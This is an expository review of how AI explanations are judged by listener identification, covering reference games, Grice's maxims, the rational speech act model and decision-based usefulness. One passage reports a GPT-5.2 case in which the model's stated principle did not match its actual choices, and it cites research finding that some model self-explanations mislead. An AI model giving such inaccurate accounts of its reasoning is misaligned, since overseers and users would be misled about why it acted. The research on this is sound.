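# Judging AI explanations by whether a listener can identify what they refer to

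## What it means to judge an explanation by its listener

An explanation of an AI system is a text, or a set of highlighted words or concepts, meant to tell a person why the system produced an output or what is happening inside it. One way to judge an explanation is to give it to a listener who cannot see what it describes and check whether the listener can work out what that is. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "sparrow" and gives the explanation "it has wings". The explanation is true, but it doesn't help a listener pick the label from a list of birds, since they all have wings.

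*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this problem with birds. An ordinary captioning model might describe a western grebe as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", but the same words fit a laysan albatross. Mentioning the grebe's red eye distinguishes the two. To train a system to prefer such details, Hendricks and colleagues needed to measure how well a sentence singles out a species, so they built a second model that names the species from a sentence alone. It was right for 22% of the sentences that people had written about the photographs, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing among the 200 species. They suspect that the sentences themselves caused many of the misses, because a sentence like "a white bird with grey wings" accurately describes several species.

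In this example, the label "western grebe" is the *referent*, the thing the description should pick out. The 199 other species are *distractors*, candidates the listener could wrongly choose. The *speaker* produces the explanation and the *listener* must act on it, and either can be a person or a model. *Identification success* is how often a listener who has only the explanation picks the referent from the candidates, compared with chance.

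Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, wrote the criterion down for classifiers. A classifier $C$ makes a prediction from an input $x$, an explainer $E$ passes on a short message (in their experiments, a few words taken from the input text), and a "layperson" $L$ guesses the prediction from the message. Over $N$ inputs, the communication success rate is

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ for which } L(m) = C(x)}{N}$$

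where $m$ is the message that $E$ sends about $x$. The target is whatever the classifier predicted, right or wrong. If it mistakes a grebe for an albatross, a good explanation leads the listener to "albatross". Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, use much the same test to define usefulness: an explanation is useful if a listener who never sees the image can infer the prediction from it.

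Researchers call this kind of task a *reference game*. It descends from the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis, in which a speaker sees some state of the world and sends a signal, and both players win if the listener's action fits the state. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes two versions that matter for AI explanations. In a discriminative game, the listener scores how well the referent and some distractors fit the message, and wins if the referent scores highest. In a generative game, the listener has no candidates and rebuilds the referent from the message, and the score is how close the copy comes to the original. That score doesn't measure whether the message would have fitted something else just as well.

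### Candidates, listeners and chance

A hit rate means little unless we know who was guessing and what options they had. "It has wings" is an excellent explanation if the alternatives are "cat" and "truck". Denamganaï's experiments show how much the options can matter. Automated judges used written explanations of the internal states of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to match a short account to the right conversation. They got 58 to 74% of the way from an uninformed score to a perfect one. When they instead had to tell the true account of a conversation from fluent fakes that altered one or two of its claims, the explanations got them at most about 18% of the way. A judge that read the conversation got at least 92% of the way, so the task was doable.

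It also matters whether the speaker knows the list, because a speaker who can see the distractors can choose words that exclude them. An explainer attached to a working model usually can't see them, so its explanation has to distinguish the referent from whatever alternatives the reader has in mind.

Whether an explanation can be understood depends on the listener. Teneggi and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis explained in terms of clinical markers, which a doctor can follow but the patient would not understand. Treviso and Martins used a simple model as their layperson listener because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations, and its score would then reflect its own abilities.

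Then there is chance. A hit rate of 22% is 44 times chance with 200 species and slightly below chance with four. Lopsided predictions make this worse. If a medical model declares 90% of patients healthy, a listener who ignores the explanation and always answers "healthy" scores 90%. A fairer number is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

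where $s$ is the score with the explanation and $f$ the floor, the score without it. Going from 90% to 95% is a gain of one half. Denamganaï sets the floor by giving the judges shuffled evidence, because a list of candidates can betray the right answer on its own.

### Predictions, features and activations

AI explanations have three kinds of referent. The easiest to understand is a *prediction*, which is the output, such as a species or a diagnosis, that a model gave for one input. The distractors are the other outputs the model could have given. In one of Teneggi and colleagues' examples, the prediction is that a chest X-ray shows signs of lung opacity, and the explanation is a short list of findings, such as edema and pneumothorax.

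A *feature* is a neuron, or a direction in a model's internal space, that responds to some kind of input. To label a feature, a person or another model examines the inputs that activate it most and writes down what they have in common (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the paper that describes this process, also recounts an experiment in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". A listener who has only the label "Texas" might have to pick the right feature from several, or pick the passages of text that activate it.

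A language model converts words into long lists of numbers and then back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the lists in the middle are called *activations*. Each activation is the list at one layer of the network and one position in the text. Unlike a feature, which stays the same from one input to the next, an activation is specific to its place in a text and can combine many features. A natural language autoencoder is made by training one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description, so it is an example of the generative game.

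The three differ in how easily anyone can check a description. A reader can compare a description of a grebe with the photograph, but nobody can tell whether a few thousand numbers concern Texas by looking at them.

### Grice's maxims

Philosophy of language has a standard account of how a true remark can still be a bad one. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that conversation is usually a joint effort. He proposed his *cooperative principle*, that speakers should make their contribution "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs", by the purpose of the exchange, and placed four groups of maxims under it. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, restated the maxims for the narrow task of choosing a phrase that identifies a physical object.

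| Maxim | Grice's wording | For a phrase that picks out an object |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and not more so | Give the hearer enough to identify the object, and no more |
| Quality | "Try to make your contribution one that is true" | Describe the object accurately |
| Relation | "Be relevant" | Leave out attributes that rule out no other object |
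| Manner | "Be perspicuous": avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly | Keep the phrase short |

Grice illustrates his maxim of quantity with two people mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. The explanation "It has wings" gives the listener too little information to identify what it refers to.

Listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, so they read meaning into apparent breaches. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. Grice called such an inference an *implicature*. The maxims can also conflict. Someone who is asked where C lives and answers "somewhere in the South of France" gives less information than the listener needs, presumably because they lack the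 evidence to name a town. An explainer scored on whether a listener can identify what it refers to faces the same conflict, and the score favors being specific even when that goes beyond the evidence.

Grice tended to treat the requirement to be truthful separately from the other maxims, because they apply only if the speaker is meeting it. It is reasonable to assume that two people mending a car are being truthful with each other, but much less safe to assume this of a model trained to produce explanations. The maxims have still influenced the study of explanation. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports Hilton's argument that explanations are conversations and should therefore follow the maxims.

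### Saying enough to exclude the distractors

Dale and Reiter wanted a procedure that a computer could run, so they represent each object as a set of attributes with values, such as the value "black" for colour. A set of attributes is a *distinguishing description* of the referent if every attribute in it is true of the referent and, for every distractor, at least one attribute in it is false. Suppose the referent is a small black dog and the distractors are a large white dog and a small black cat. "The black dog" works because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat. "The small dog" also works, as does "the small black dog", though the latter includes an unnecessary word. Dale and Reiter add that the hearer must be able to see that the description fits, so asking for the magenta plug doesn't help if the hearer cannot tell magenta from maroon.

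Finding the *shortest* such description is equivalent to covering a set with as few subsets as possible. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Trying all combinations means checking over 6,000 descriptions if the shortest one uses four of 20 attributes, and over two million if it uses five of 50.

People don't seem to look for the shortest description. Shown a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, they tend to say "the white bird", although "the bird" would do. Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm imitates this. It goes through a fixed list of attributes in order of preference, keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining distractor, and stops when no distractors remain. It never removes an attribute it has chosen. If colour comes first on the list, "white" rules out the black cup and "bird" then rules out the white cup. The result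 is "the white bird", because the algorithm keeps "white" even though "bird" alone would have been enough. The later paper *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* reduces the maxims to the rule "Don't include elements that don't do anything" for such programs.

Dale and Reiter set two requirements besides identification that are easy to lose when the idea is applied to AI. First, a good referring expression must avoid suggesting anything false. In a room with one table, "sit by the brown wooden table" may leave the hearer wondering why the wood matters. Second, the description must be true, because their program chooses only among attributes that its database lists for the object. If a description is scored only by how often listeners pick the right candidate, a false one that leads them there scores as well as a true one.

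In conversation, unlike in a one-shot explanation, the listener can also question a description and help amend it. Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, modelled reference as joint work, drawing on experiments in which people described abstract tangram figures to each other. One speaker describes a figure as "the guy reading", holding his book to the left. The partner asks "kind of standing up?", and the two settle on the amended version. Goodman and Frank explain in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that later work instead replaced Grice's list of maxims with a single calculation of what an utterance does for the listener.

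### Three other standards

People often judge explanations by criteria other than identification. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg separate *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce explanations that sound right, but nothing ties them to what the model being explained did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

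Identification is different from both. Hendricks and colleagues explicitly set out to justify a label from the visible evidence, not to report how the network reached it. A sentence about a red eye can lead a listener to "western grebe" even if the classifier never used the eye. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody observes the reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

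The remaining standard is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on *new* inputs, which researchers call simulatability. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models to classify cases, such as heart patients, and explain each answer. Other models then predicted the original model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. By the gain formula above, explanations produced 11 to 37% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues treat this as a test of faithfulness, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability to measure usefulness. Both interpretations seem defensible, and the number is the same under either.

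Roughly 5 to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. A listener could easily have guessed the original answer from that explanation.

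### Necessary, sufficient or neither

That case counts against the idea that identification is sufficient for a good explanation, and there are cruder cases. The easiest way to win the game is to give away the answer. "This is a western grebe because it has feathers" lets the listener identify the label every time without explaining anything. Treviso and Martins, who also trained the explainer and layperson together, worried that the pair would settle on a trivial code, and partly for that reason they banned the explainer from using stopwords (words like "the"). Šekrst and Geld argue similarly that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

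Suppose the classifier answers "western grebe" because of the water in the background. "There is water in the picture" is then a faithful explanation, but it doesn't help a listener choose among waterbirds. One could call it a bad explanation, or a good explanation of a bad classifier. If the second description is right, an explanation can fail the listener's test and still be worth having. That counts against treating identification as necessary, even though the uselessness of "it has wings" makes necessity look like a safer claim than sufficiency. Whether identification is necessary, sufficient or neither therefore remains an open question.

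## The rational speech act model and what it says about explanations

The *rational speech act* (RSA) model calculates what a listener can infer from a speaker's choice of words. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) proposed it for reference games in which the speaker has a single word to pick out an object. The model assumes only that speakers try to be informative, and works out what a listener who knows this should conclude. Applied to AI explanations, the calculation gives exact versions of two common complaints, that an explanation is uninformative and that it is true but misleading.

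### From literal meaning to implicature

Goodman and Frank illustrate the model with the faces of three friends. A has glasses and a hat, B has only glasses, and C has neither. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say only "glasses" or "hat". People who hear "my friend has glasses" tend to pick B, although the sentence is also true of A. RSA reproduces this inference in three steps.

It starts with a *literal listener*, who uses only what the words mean:

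$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto T(u,w)\,P(w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible referent and $u$ is the message. $T(u,w)$ is 1 if the message is true of that referent and 0 otherwise, and $P(w)$ is the prior, the probability the listener gave the referent before hearing the message. The symbol $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If the three friends are equally likely, a literal listener who hears "glasses" gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, and one who hears "hat" gives A a probability of 1.

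The *pragmatic speaker* chooses a message for its effect on that listener:

$$S(u \mid w) \propto e^{\alpha\,(\ln L_0(w \mid u)\, -\, c(u))}$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the message's utility, which is how sure the literal listener becomes of the right referent, minus the cost $c(u)$ of producing the message, such as its length. The rationality parameter $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker chooses the message with the highest utility. If all messages cost the same, each message's weight is the literal listener's probability of the right referent raised to the power $\alpha$. For a speaker thinking of A, "hat" has weight 1 and "glasses" has weight $(1/2)^\alpha$. This speaker says "glasses" one time in three at $\alpha = 1$ and one time in 17 at $\alpha = 4$. A speaker thinking of B can only say "glasses".

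Finally, the *pragmatic listener* uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the message to the referent:

$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, a speaker thinking of B always says "glasses" and a speaker thinking of A says it a third of the time, so B's share is $1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4$. At $\alpha = 4$, B's share is $1/(1 + 1/17) = 17/18$.

| | A (glasses and hat) | B (glasses only) | C (neither) |
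|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief on "glasses" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| How often the speaker says "glasses", α = 1 | 1/3 | 1 | never |
| Pragmatic listener's belief on "glasses", α = 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| How often the speaker says "glasses", α = 4 | 1/17 | 1 | never |
| Pragmatic listener's belief on "glasses", α = 4 | 1/18 | 17/18 | 0 |

Costs weaken the inference. If "hat" costs ln 2 (about 0.69) more than "glasses", the extra cost exactly cancels the advantage of "hat". A speaker thinking of A then says each word half the time, and the pragmatic listener's confidence in B drops to 2/3, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Frank and Goodman treated the cost as constant and set $\alpha$ to 1 in their experiments, so the speaker weights each true word by one over the number of objects it fits.

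People's bets in those experiments matched the predictions almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 for listeners. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that a literal listener with the same priors predicted people's choices just as well. Pragmatic reasoning could settle the answer in only about 17% of the original trials. RSA therefore seems safer as an account of what listeners *could* infer than of what they actually infer.

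### From friends to predictions

The same arithmetic applies to a classifier. Let A be "western grebe", which has a white neck and a red eye; B be "Laysan albatross", which has a white neck but no red eye; and C be "American crow", which has neither. The classifier has labelled a photograph with one of these species, the explainer mentions one feature of that species, and a listener who can't see the photograph has to name the label. After hearing "white neck", the literal listener assigns probability 1/2 each to grebe and albatross. The pragmatic listener at $\alpha = 4$ assigns probability 17/18 to albatross, because an explainer describing a grebe would probably have mentioned the red eye.

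The prior matters here too. Suppose the photographs come from a lake, and the classifier answers "grebe" 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. A literal listener who hears "white neck" now gives albatross a probability of 1/9. With Frank and Goodman's simple rule for the speaker and $\alpha = 1$, the pragmatic listener gives it 3/11, which is more than double, but grebe is still the better guess. So an explanation that succeeds when the candidates are equally likely can fail when one of them is common.

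Whether a friend is wearing a hat is a fact about the friend, but it's less clear what makes "red eye" true of a classifier's prediction. It could be true because grebes have red eyes, or only if the classifier used the eye. The equations work with either definition of $T$, but the answers can differ. Suppose the classifier recognizes both species by their necks alone. If only the features it used count as true, the explainer can say only "white neck" about either prediction, and even the pragmatic listener gives each species a probability of 1/2. Requiring faithfulness then lowers identification success through no fault of the explainer.

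### Uninformative explanations

The explainer could also say "it has wings", which is the simplest formal version of an uninformative explanation. It is true of all three species, so the probability the literal listener gives each one stays at 1/3.

A pragmatic listener assumes that the explainer chose its one message to be informative. At $\alpha = 1$, such an explainer would say "it has wings" for 2/11 of grebes, 2/5 of albatrosses and every crow, since nothing else it could say is true of a crow. The listener therefore gives the label "crow" a probability of 55/87, or about 63%. If the explainer actually says "it has wings" for every bird, this inference is baseless and the correct probability is still 1/3 for each label.

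Someone who takes an explanation literally therefore learns nothing from it if it is true of every candidate. Someone who also considers why the explainer chose it learns nothing only if the explainer was equally likely to give it whatever the prediction was. A listener who is wrong about the explainer's habits can infer a good deal from an uninformative explanation.

### True explanations that mislead

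Suppose the explainer picks one of the predicted species' features at random. It gives "white neck" for a grebe half the time and for an albatross every time. The correct probability of an albatross given "white neck" is then $1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3$. A pragmatic listener assigns this a probability of 3/4, or 17/18 at $\alpha = 4$. Out of 180 "white neck" explanations, the listener at $\alpha = 4$ expects about 10 to refer to grebes, but about 60 will.

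All of those explanations are true, but in the 60 cases the implicature that the bird has no red eye is false. The explainer picks a true message at random, which is what the speaker's formula gives at $\alpha = 0$, so the listener's mistake is to assume that the explainer's $\alpha$ is higher than it is.

Identification success can hide this mistake. For example, suppose a classifier predicts grebe and albatross equally often and never predicts crow. The literal listener guesses when the words fit more than one species equally well, and the pragmatic listener picks whichever species seems more likely.

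| Explainer | Literal listener is right | Pragmatic listener is right |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a true feature at random | 62.5% | 75% |
| Chooses informatively, α = 4 | 73.5% | 97% |

The pragmatic listener does better with either explainer. Overconfidence doesn't hurt the listener's accuracy in this game, because albatross is the better guess for "white neck" whether its probability is 2/3 or 17/18. It would matter to someone whose decisions depend on how confident they are, such as a doctor who orders a second test only if the chance of error is above 10%. To detect overconfidence, an experimenter would have to ask listeners how sure they are and compare that with how often they are right.

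A sensible listener might admit to not knowing what sort of explainer this is. Goodman and Frank describe an extension, *uncertain RSA*, in which the listener infers the speaker's type $s$ along with the referent:

$$L(w, s \mid u) \propto S(u \mid w, s)\,P(s)\,P(w)$$

If the listener thinks the explainer is equally likely to be random or to have $\alpha = 4$, "white neck" makes albatross 78% likely. If the explainer is in fact random, 78% is still too high, but it is much closer to the correct value of 2/3 than 17/18 is.

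### How far an explanation should move the listener

Chu condenses much of this into one formula in the blog post *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*. For an input $x$, a label $y$ and an explanation $e$,

$$P(y \mid x, e) = \frac{P(e \mid x, y)}{P(e \mid x)} \cdot P(y \mid x)$$

The fraction, which Chu calls the explanatory multiplier, is the probability of the explanation given this label divided by its overall probability. An explanation that is more likely under this label than overall raises the label's probability. If the explanation is equally likely under every label, the multiplier is 1 and the label's probability stays the same.

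In the random explainer example, the three predictions are equally likely and the listener can't see the photograph. "White neck" comes up for every albatross, half of the grebes and no crows, which is half of all predictions. The multiplier for albatross is $1 \div 1/2 = 2$, which raises its probability from 1/3 to 2/3. The multiplier for grebe is $1/2 \div 1/2 = 1$, so although "white neck" is true of grebes, hearing it doesn't make "grebe" any more likely to the listener.

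What $y$ stands for matters a lot. Chu calls it the true label and hopes that explanations will improve predictive accuracy. But suppose the listener can see the photograph, and the explainer computed its explanation from the photograph and the classifier's output, which itself depends only on the photograph. Then, for a given photograph, the explanation is the same whichever species the bird really is, so the multiplier is always 1. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove more generally that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal listener who already has both. Their ideal listener knows exactly how inputs relate to true states of the world and misses nothing, but an explanation can still help a real person who overlooked the red eye.

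The formula is easier to justify if $y$ is the classifier's *prediction*, and the listener doesn't know the prediction or how the classifier works. The listener can then learn something from the explanation even while looking at the photograph. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) use Bayes' rule in this way to model how people guess an image classifier's answer from a heatmap. They set $P(e \mid x, y)$ to how likely people would be to give that explanation for that label themselves, and the results closely matched people's guesses (a rank correlation of 0.86). If people do interpret explanations this way, they will misinterpret them wherever the explainer's habits differ from their own.

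Chu also uses the formula to choose explanations, weighting each one by how common it is and by how well it leads a guesser to the right label. One way to train such an explainer is to have it imitate human explanations, then improve it against a frozen model of a human guesser while keeping it close to the way people explain. Another is to use reinforcement learning to train a single model to produce an explanation and then a label, rewarding it when the label is right. The second option looks riskier because that reward doesn't stop the explanation from containing the answer. Teneggi and colleagues also built their trained explainer on RSA.

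### Explainers that ignore how people read them

Feng and Tan (2022), in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*, argue that existing explainers don't account for how listeners will interpret their explanations. Their first example is a person whose loan application an AI system rejected. A list of the features that counted against the applicant is little help, because the applicant wants to know what to do differently. The applicant might be able to act on "increase annual income by $5k" but not on "decrease age by 2". To tell these apart, the explainer has to know what this applicant can realistically change, which takes much more knowledge than predicting repayment does.

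To formalize the argument, Feng and Tan add one more step to RSA, a speaker who anticipates the *pragmatic* listener. With equal costs and $\alpha = 1$, this speaker would describe a grebe as having a "white neck" one time in five instead of one in three, because it expects the listener to take those words to mean an albatross. They call this a level-1 speaker and reserve "pragmatic" for it, whereas most of the RSA literature, including the equations above, uses "pragmatic" for what they call the "level-0 speaker".

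Feng and Tan say that existing explainers loosely resemble level-0 speakers, but even this seems to overstate the resemblance. A level-0 speaker picks words that rule out the alternatives for a literal listener. A method that ranks features by their importance to the prediction doesn't consider what the listener might confuse the prediction with, so the random explainer may be the closer comparison.

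Feng and Tan's first example is LIME, a method that scores how much each word or image region contributed to a prediction. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with blue for parts that supported the prediction, red for parts that counted against it, and darker shades for stronger effects. The designers assume that everyone can tell the colours apart, links blue with "for" and red with "against", and reads the shades as numbers. A reader who is colourblind or has learned other associations for the colours can therefore misunderstand accurate scores. Feng and Tan propose learning from listeners' reactions. A developer could show half of the users blue and red and the other half green and red, record how they respond, and keep adjusting the colours for each user.

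The other example concerns explanations that people write for AI systems to imitate. The annotators of the e-SNLI dataset received pairs of sentences already labeled with their logical relation. They highlighted the words that mattered most for the label and explained why it was right, writing as one human to another. When an AI system produces the same explanation, readers know it came from an AI and may interpret it differently. Feng and Tan therefore want annotators to write as if they were the AI, for a reader who believes that an AI is speaking. They also consider hiding from readers that the speaker is an AI, but warn that the consequences could be catastrophic once readers found out. They prefer to inform the AI of how people perceive it.

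Some evidence supports the premise of this second proposal. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) had people play a game much like the one with the hat and glasses. Players put an average of 60 points out of 100 on the implied object when they believed ChatGPT had sent the message, compared with 71 when they believed an adult had. These results don't show whether retrained explainers would be easier to understand, and Feng and Tan tested neither proposal.

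The heatmap example fits Feng and Tan's theory less well. A reader who takes red to mean "for" has misunderstood what the color means, and could make that mistake without thinking about the speaker's intentions. Feng and Tan concede that it is debatable whether explainers need to model pragmatic reasoning, or could instead capture everything about the listener in a better account of what messages mean to them. A deeper problem, they say, is that RSA normally assumes both parties share a model of the world, including which messages are true in which situations. People and AI systems may not share one, and an explainer's approximation of a person's world model could be wrong in ways that are hard to measure.

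### Which assumptions fail when the speaker is a model

It is reasonable to assume that a speaker and listener share the meaning of "red eye", but much less reasonable to assume this for descriptions of an activation, since nobody has a list of which descriptions are true of which numbers. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated listeners who had learned the words for colours and shapes imperfectly. Pragmatic listeners found the right picture 85.6% of the time with a speaker who spelled things out for a literal listener, and 81.2% with a terser speaker who relied on them to draw inferences. Literal listeners scored almost the same, at 85.5% and 80.5%. Explicit speech helped far more than pragmatic listening did, which is a reason for explainers to spell things out when they can't be sure the reader understands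 their terms.

RSA also assumes that speakers never say anything false. If an explainer wrongly says "red eye" about an albatross prediction, $T$ is zero for albatross, so the listener becomes certain of grebe, and further reasoning cannot change that. A listener who knows that the explainer makes this mistake for one albatross in ten, and otherwise picks true features at random, should assign grebe a probability of only 5/6.

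The basic model also assumes that the speaker knows the answer. Goodman and Frank relax this assumption by averaging a message's utility over every state the speaker considers possible. A message that might be false then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so a speaker with the slightest doubt that the eye is red will say "white neck". Someone who hears "white neck" from such a speaker shouldn't conclude that the eye isn't red.

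A less obvious assumption is that the listener knows what else the speaker could have said. In the bird example, add the message "white neck but no red eye". This fits only the albatross, so it is as good a description of an albatross as "red eye" is of a grebe. An informative explainer will now use the bare "white neck" equally rarely for both, and the pragmatic listener falls back to 1/2 at every value of $\alpha$. One extra option has wiped out the whole implicature. (A higher cost for the longer message would restore part of it.)

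An explainer that writes free text has an unlimited number of alternatives to choose from, and Goodman and Frank left open how people work out what those are. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) has a language model propose them, and finds the model's proposals comparable in quality to ones that people wrote. This makes the calculation possible for ordinary sentences, but a plausible list isn't necessarily the one a particular explainer was choosing from.

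The most important assumption is that the speaker chose these words for a reason. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) treats it as the basis of pragmatic inference, and cites an experiment in which listeners stopped drawing such inferences when the experimenters described the speaker as impaired and the speaker habitually gave unnecessary detail. Language models show some of the same habits. In *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, Jian and Siddharth (2024) compared the scores that Llama3-8B and an RSA speaker gave to descriptions of furniture in 2,940 reference games. The scores were positively correlated, but Llama3-8B tended to prefer literal descriptions to pragmatic ones.

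That model was small and is now old, but more recent work still finds a gap. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites evidence that modern vision-language models give unnecessary details and often fail to single out the referent. It also reports that training them on estimates of where a listener would look makes their descriptions much more pragmatic. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), many language models were more accurate as pragmatic listeners than as pragmatic speakers. So whether an explainer chooses its words informatively seems to depend on how it was trained, and the listener usually can't tell.

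People may not reason about the explainer's choices. Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, told participants that a simple program was picking true messages at random, in which case the correct answer is 2/3. Most answered 1/2, as a literal listener would, and only a few assumed the program chose rationally. The overconfidence derived above is therefore a risk mainly when people think the explainer is choosing its words carefully.

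Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, are more optimistic. Their 114 participants monitored drones with an automated assistant and understood shortened alerts such as "battery low" almost as reliably as alerts that also named the drone. But many participants already knew from a briefing which battery was likely to fail. This knowledge belongs in the prior $P(w)$, so a literal listener with the same briefing could also have identified the drone.

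## Judging explanations by usefulness instead of identification

A speaker in the basic RSA model wants the listener to end up with accurate beliefs. But people often ask for an explanation because they have to decide what to do, and an accurate belief doesn't always help with that. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) considers a friend who has to cross a road. We mainly want the friend to cross safely, whatever else they learn about the road, so the paper models speakers who choose their words to improve the decisions listeners then make. On this rival view, a good explanation improves what the listener does, and identifying the referent matters only if it helps with that.

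### Goodness as a gain in reward

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) develops this view into a formal theory. A listener, Bob, knows that something happened and asks why. He considers several *causal situations*, each a complete account of which possible causes were present and what they can bring about, and gives each a prior probability. The speaker, Alice, knows which situation is the real one.

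Harding and colleagues first restrict the word "because". "F because X" is true in a situation only if X is an *actual cause* of F there. Roughly, this means that X happened and that F would not have happened without it. This rough test fails when there are two sufficient causes. If Alice got a tan in Rome and also went to a tanning salon, she would still have been tanned if she had skipped one of them. Theories of actual causation avoid this problem with other tests, such as whether the salon would have made the difference if she had never gone to Rome. Harding and colleagues accept any theory that counts both Rome and the salon as causes.

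This restriction makes answers more informative than they look. If Alice says she is tanned because she was in Rome, even a literal listener can conclude that it was sunny there, since otherwise being in Rome could not have caused the tan.

Next, Bob has a *decision problem*, which is a set of actions $a$ and a reward $R(a,w)$ for taking each action in each situation $w$. After a message $m$, he favors actions with a higher expected reward:

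$$\pi(a \mid m) \propto e^{\beta \sum_w P(w \mid m)\,R(a,w)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ he acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows he comes closer to always picking the best action. Alice values a message by the reward that a literal listener, whose choices are $\pi_0$, would get in the real situation:

$$U(m,w) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid m)\,R(a,w)$$

She tends to choose messages with a high $U$ and a low cost. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from her choice, as in ordinary RSA, and acts on the result with choices $\pi_L$. The goodness of the explanation is the reward he gets with it minus the reward he would have got without it:

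$$\text{Goodness}(m,w) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid m)\,R(a,w) - \sum_a \pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\,R(a,w)$$

If the result is negative, Alice should have said nothing.

### The thatched roof

A thatched house catches fire during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof of his own, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He considers four causal structures equally likely, and his rewards depend on which is right:

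| | Only thatch matters | Only drought matters | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose both the thatch and the drought are in fact needed. Bob starts out 3/4 sure that thatch matters. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out the second structure and raises that probability to 1. "Because of the drought" rules out the first structure and lowers it to 2/3. Either answer raises the probability of the true structure from 1/4 to 1/3, so they identify it equally well. Harding and colleagues argue that the first answer is still better, because Bob's decision depends on the thatch, not the drought.

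The payoffs support this only if Bob sometimes makes mistakes. If $p$ is the probability that thatch matters, keeping the roof is worth $1 - 2p$ on average. This is −1/2 before Alice speaks, −1 after the first answer and −1/3 after the second. Replacing the roof is worth 0, which is better in all three cases. A Bob who always picks the best action therefore replaces his roof whatever Alice says, and both answers have a goodness of zero. Harding and colleagues assume perfect choosers in most of their paper, but this example needs an imperfect one. With a literal listener at $\beta = 1$, the answers do differ:

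| Alice's answer | Probability that thatch matters | Average value of keeping the roof | How often Bob keeps it | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | −1/2 | 38% | 0 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | 1 | −1 | 27% | +0.11 |
| "Because of the drought" | 2/3 | −1/3 | 42% | −0.04 |

The drought answer is true and makes Bob more confident in the right structure, but it leaves him slightly worse off. It does more harm if he reads it pragmatically, assuming that Alice always gives the more useful of the true answers. He will then take "because of the drought" to mean that thatch played no part. As a result, he keeps his roof 73% of the time, and the goodness falls to −0.35.

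A perfect chooser can also benefit if his prior is different. Suppose Bob was 70% sure that only drought matters and gave the other structures 10% each. He would keep his roof if he heard nothing or heard about the drought, and replace it if he heard about the thatch. Only the thatch answer would change his decision, so it now has a goodness of 1, while the drought answer, taken literally, still has zero.

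### When the two criteria agree

Identification is a special case of usefulness. If the listener's action is to name the referent, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of guessing correctly. An explanation's goodness is then how much it increases that probability.

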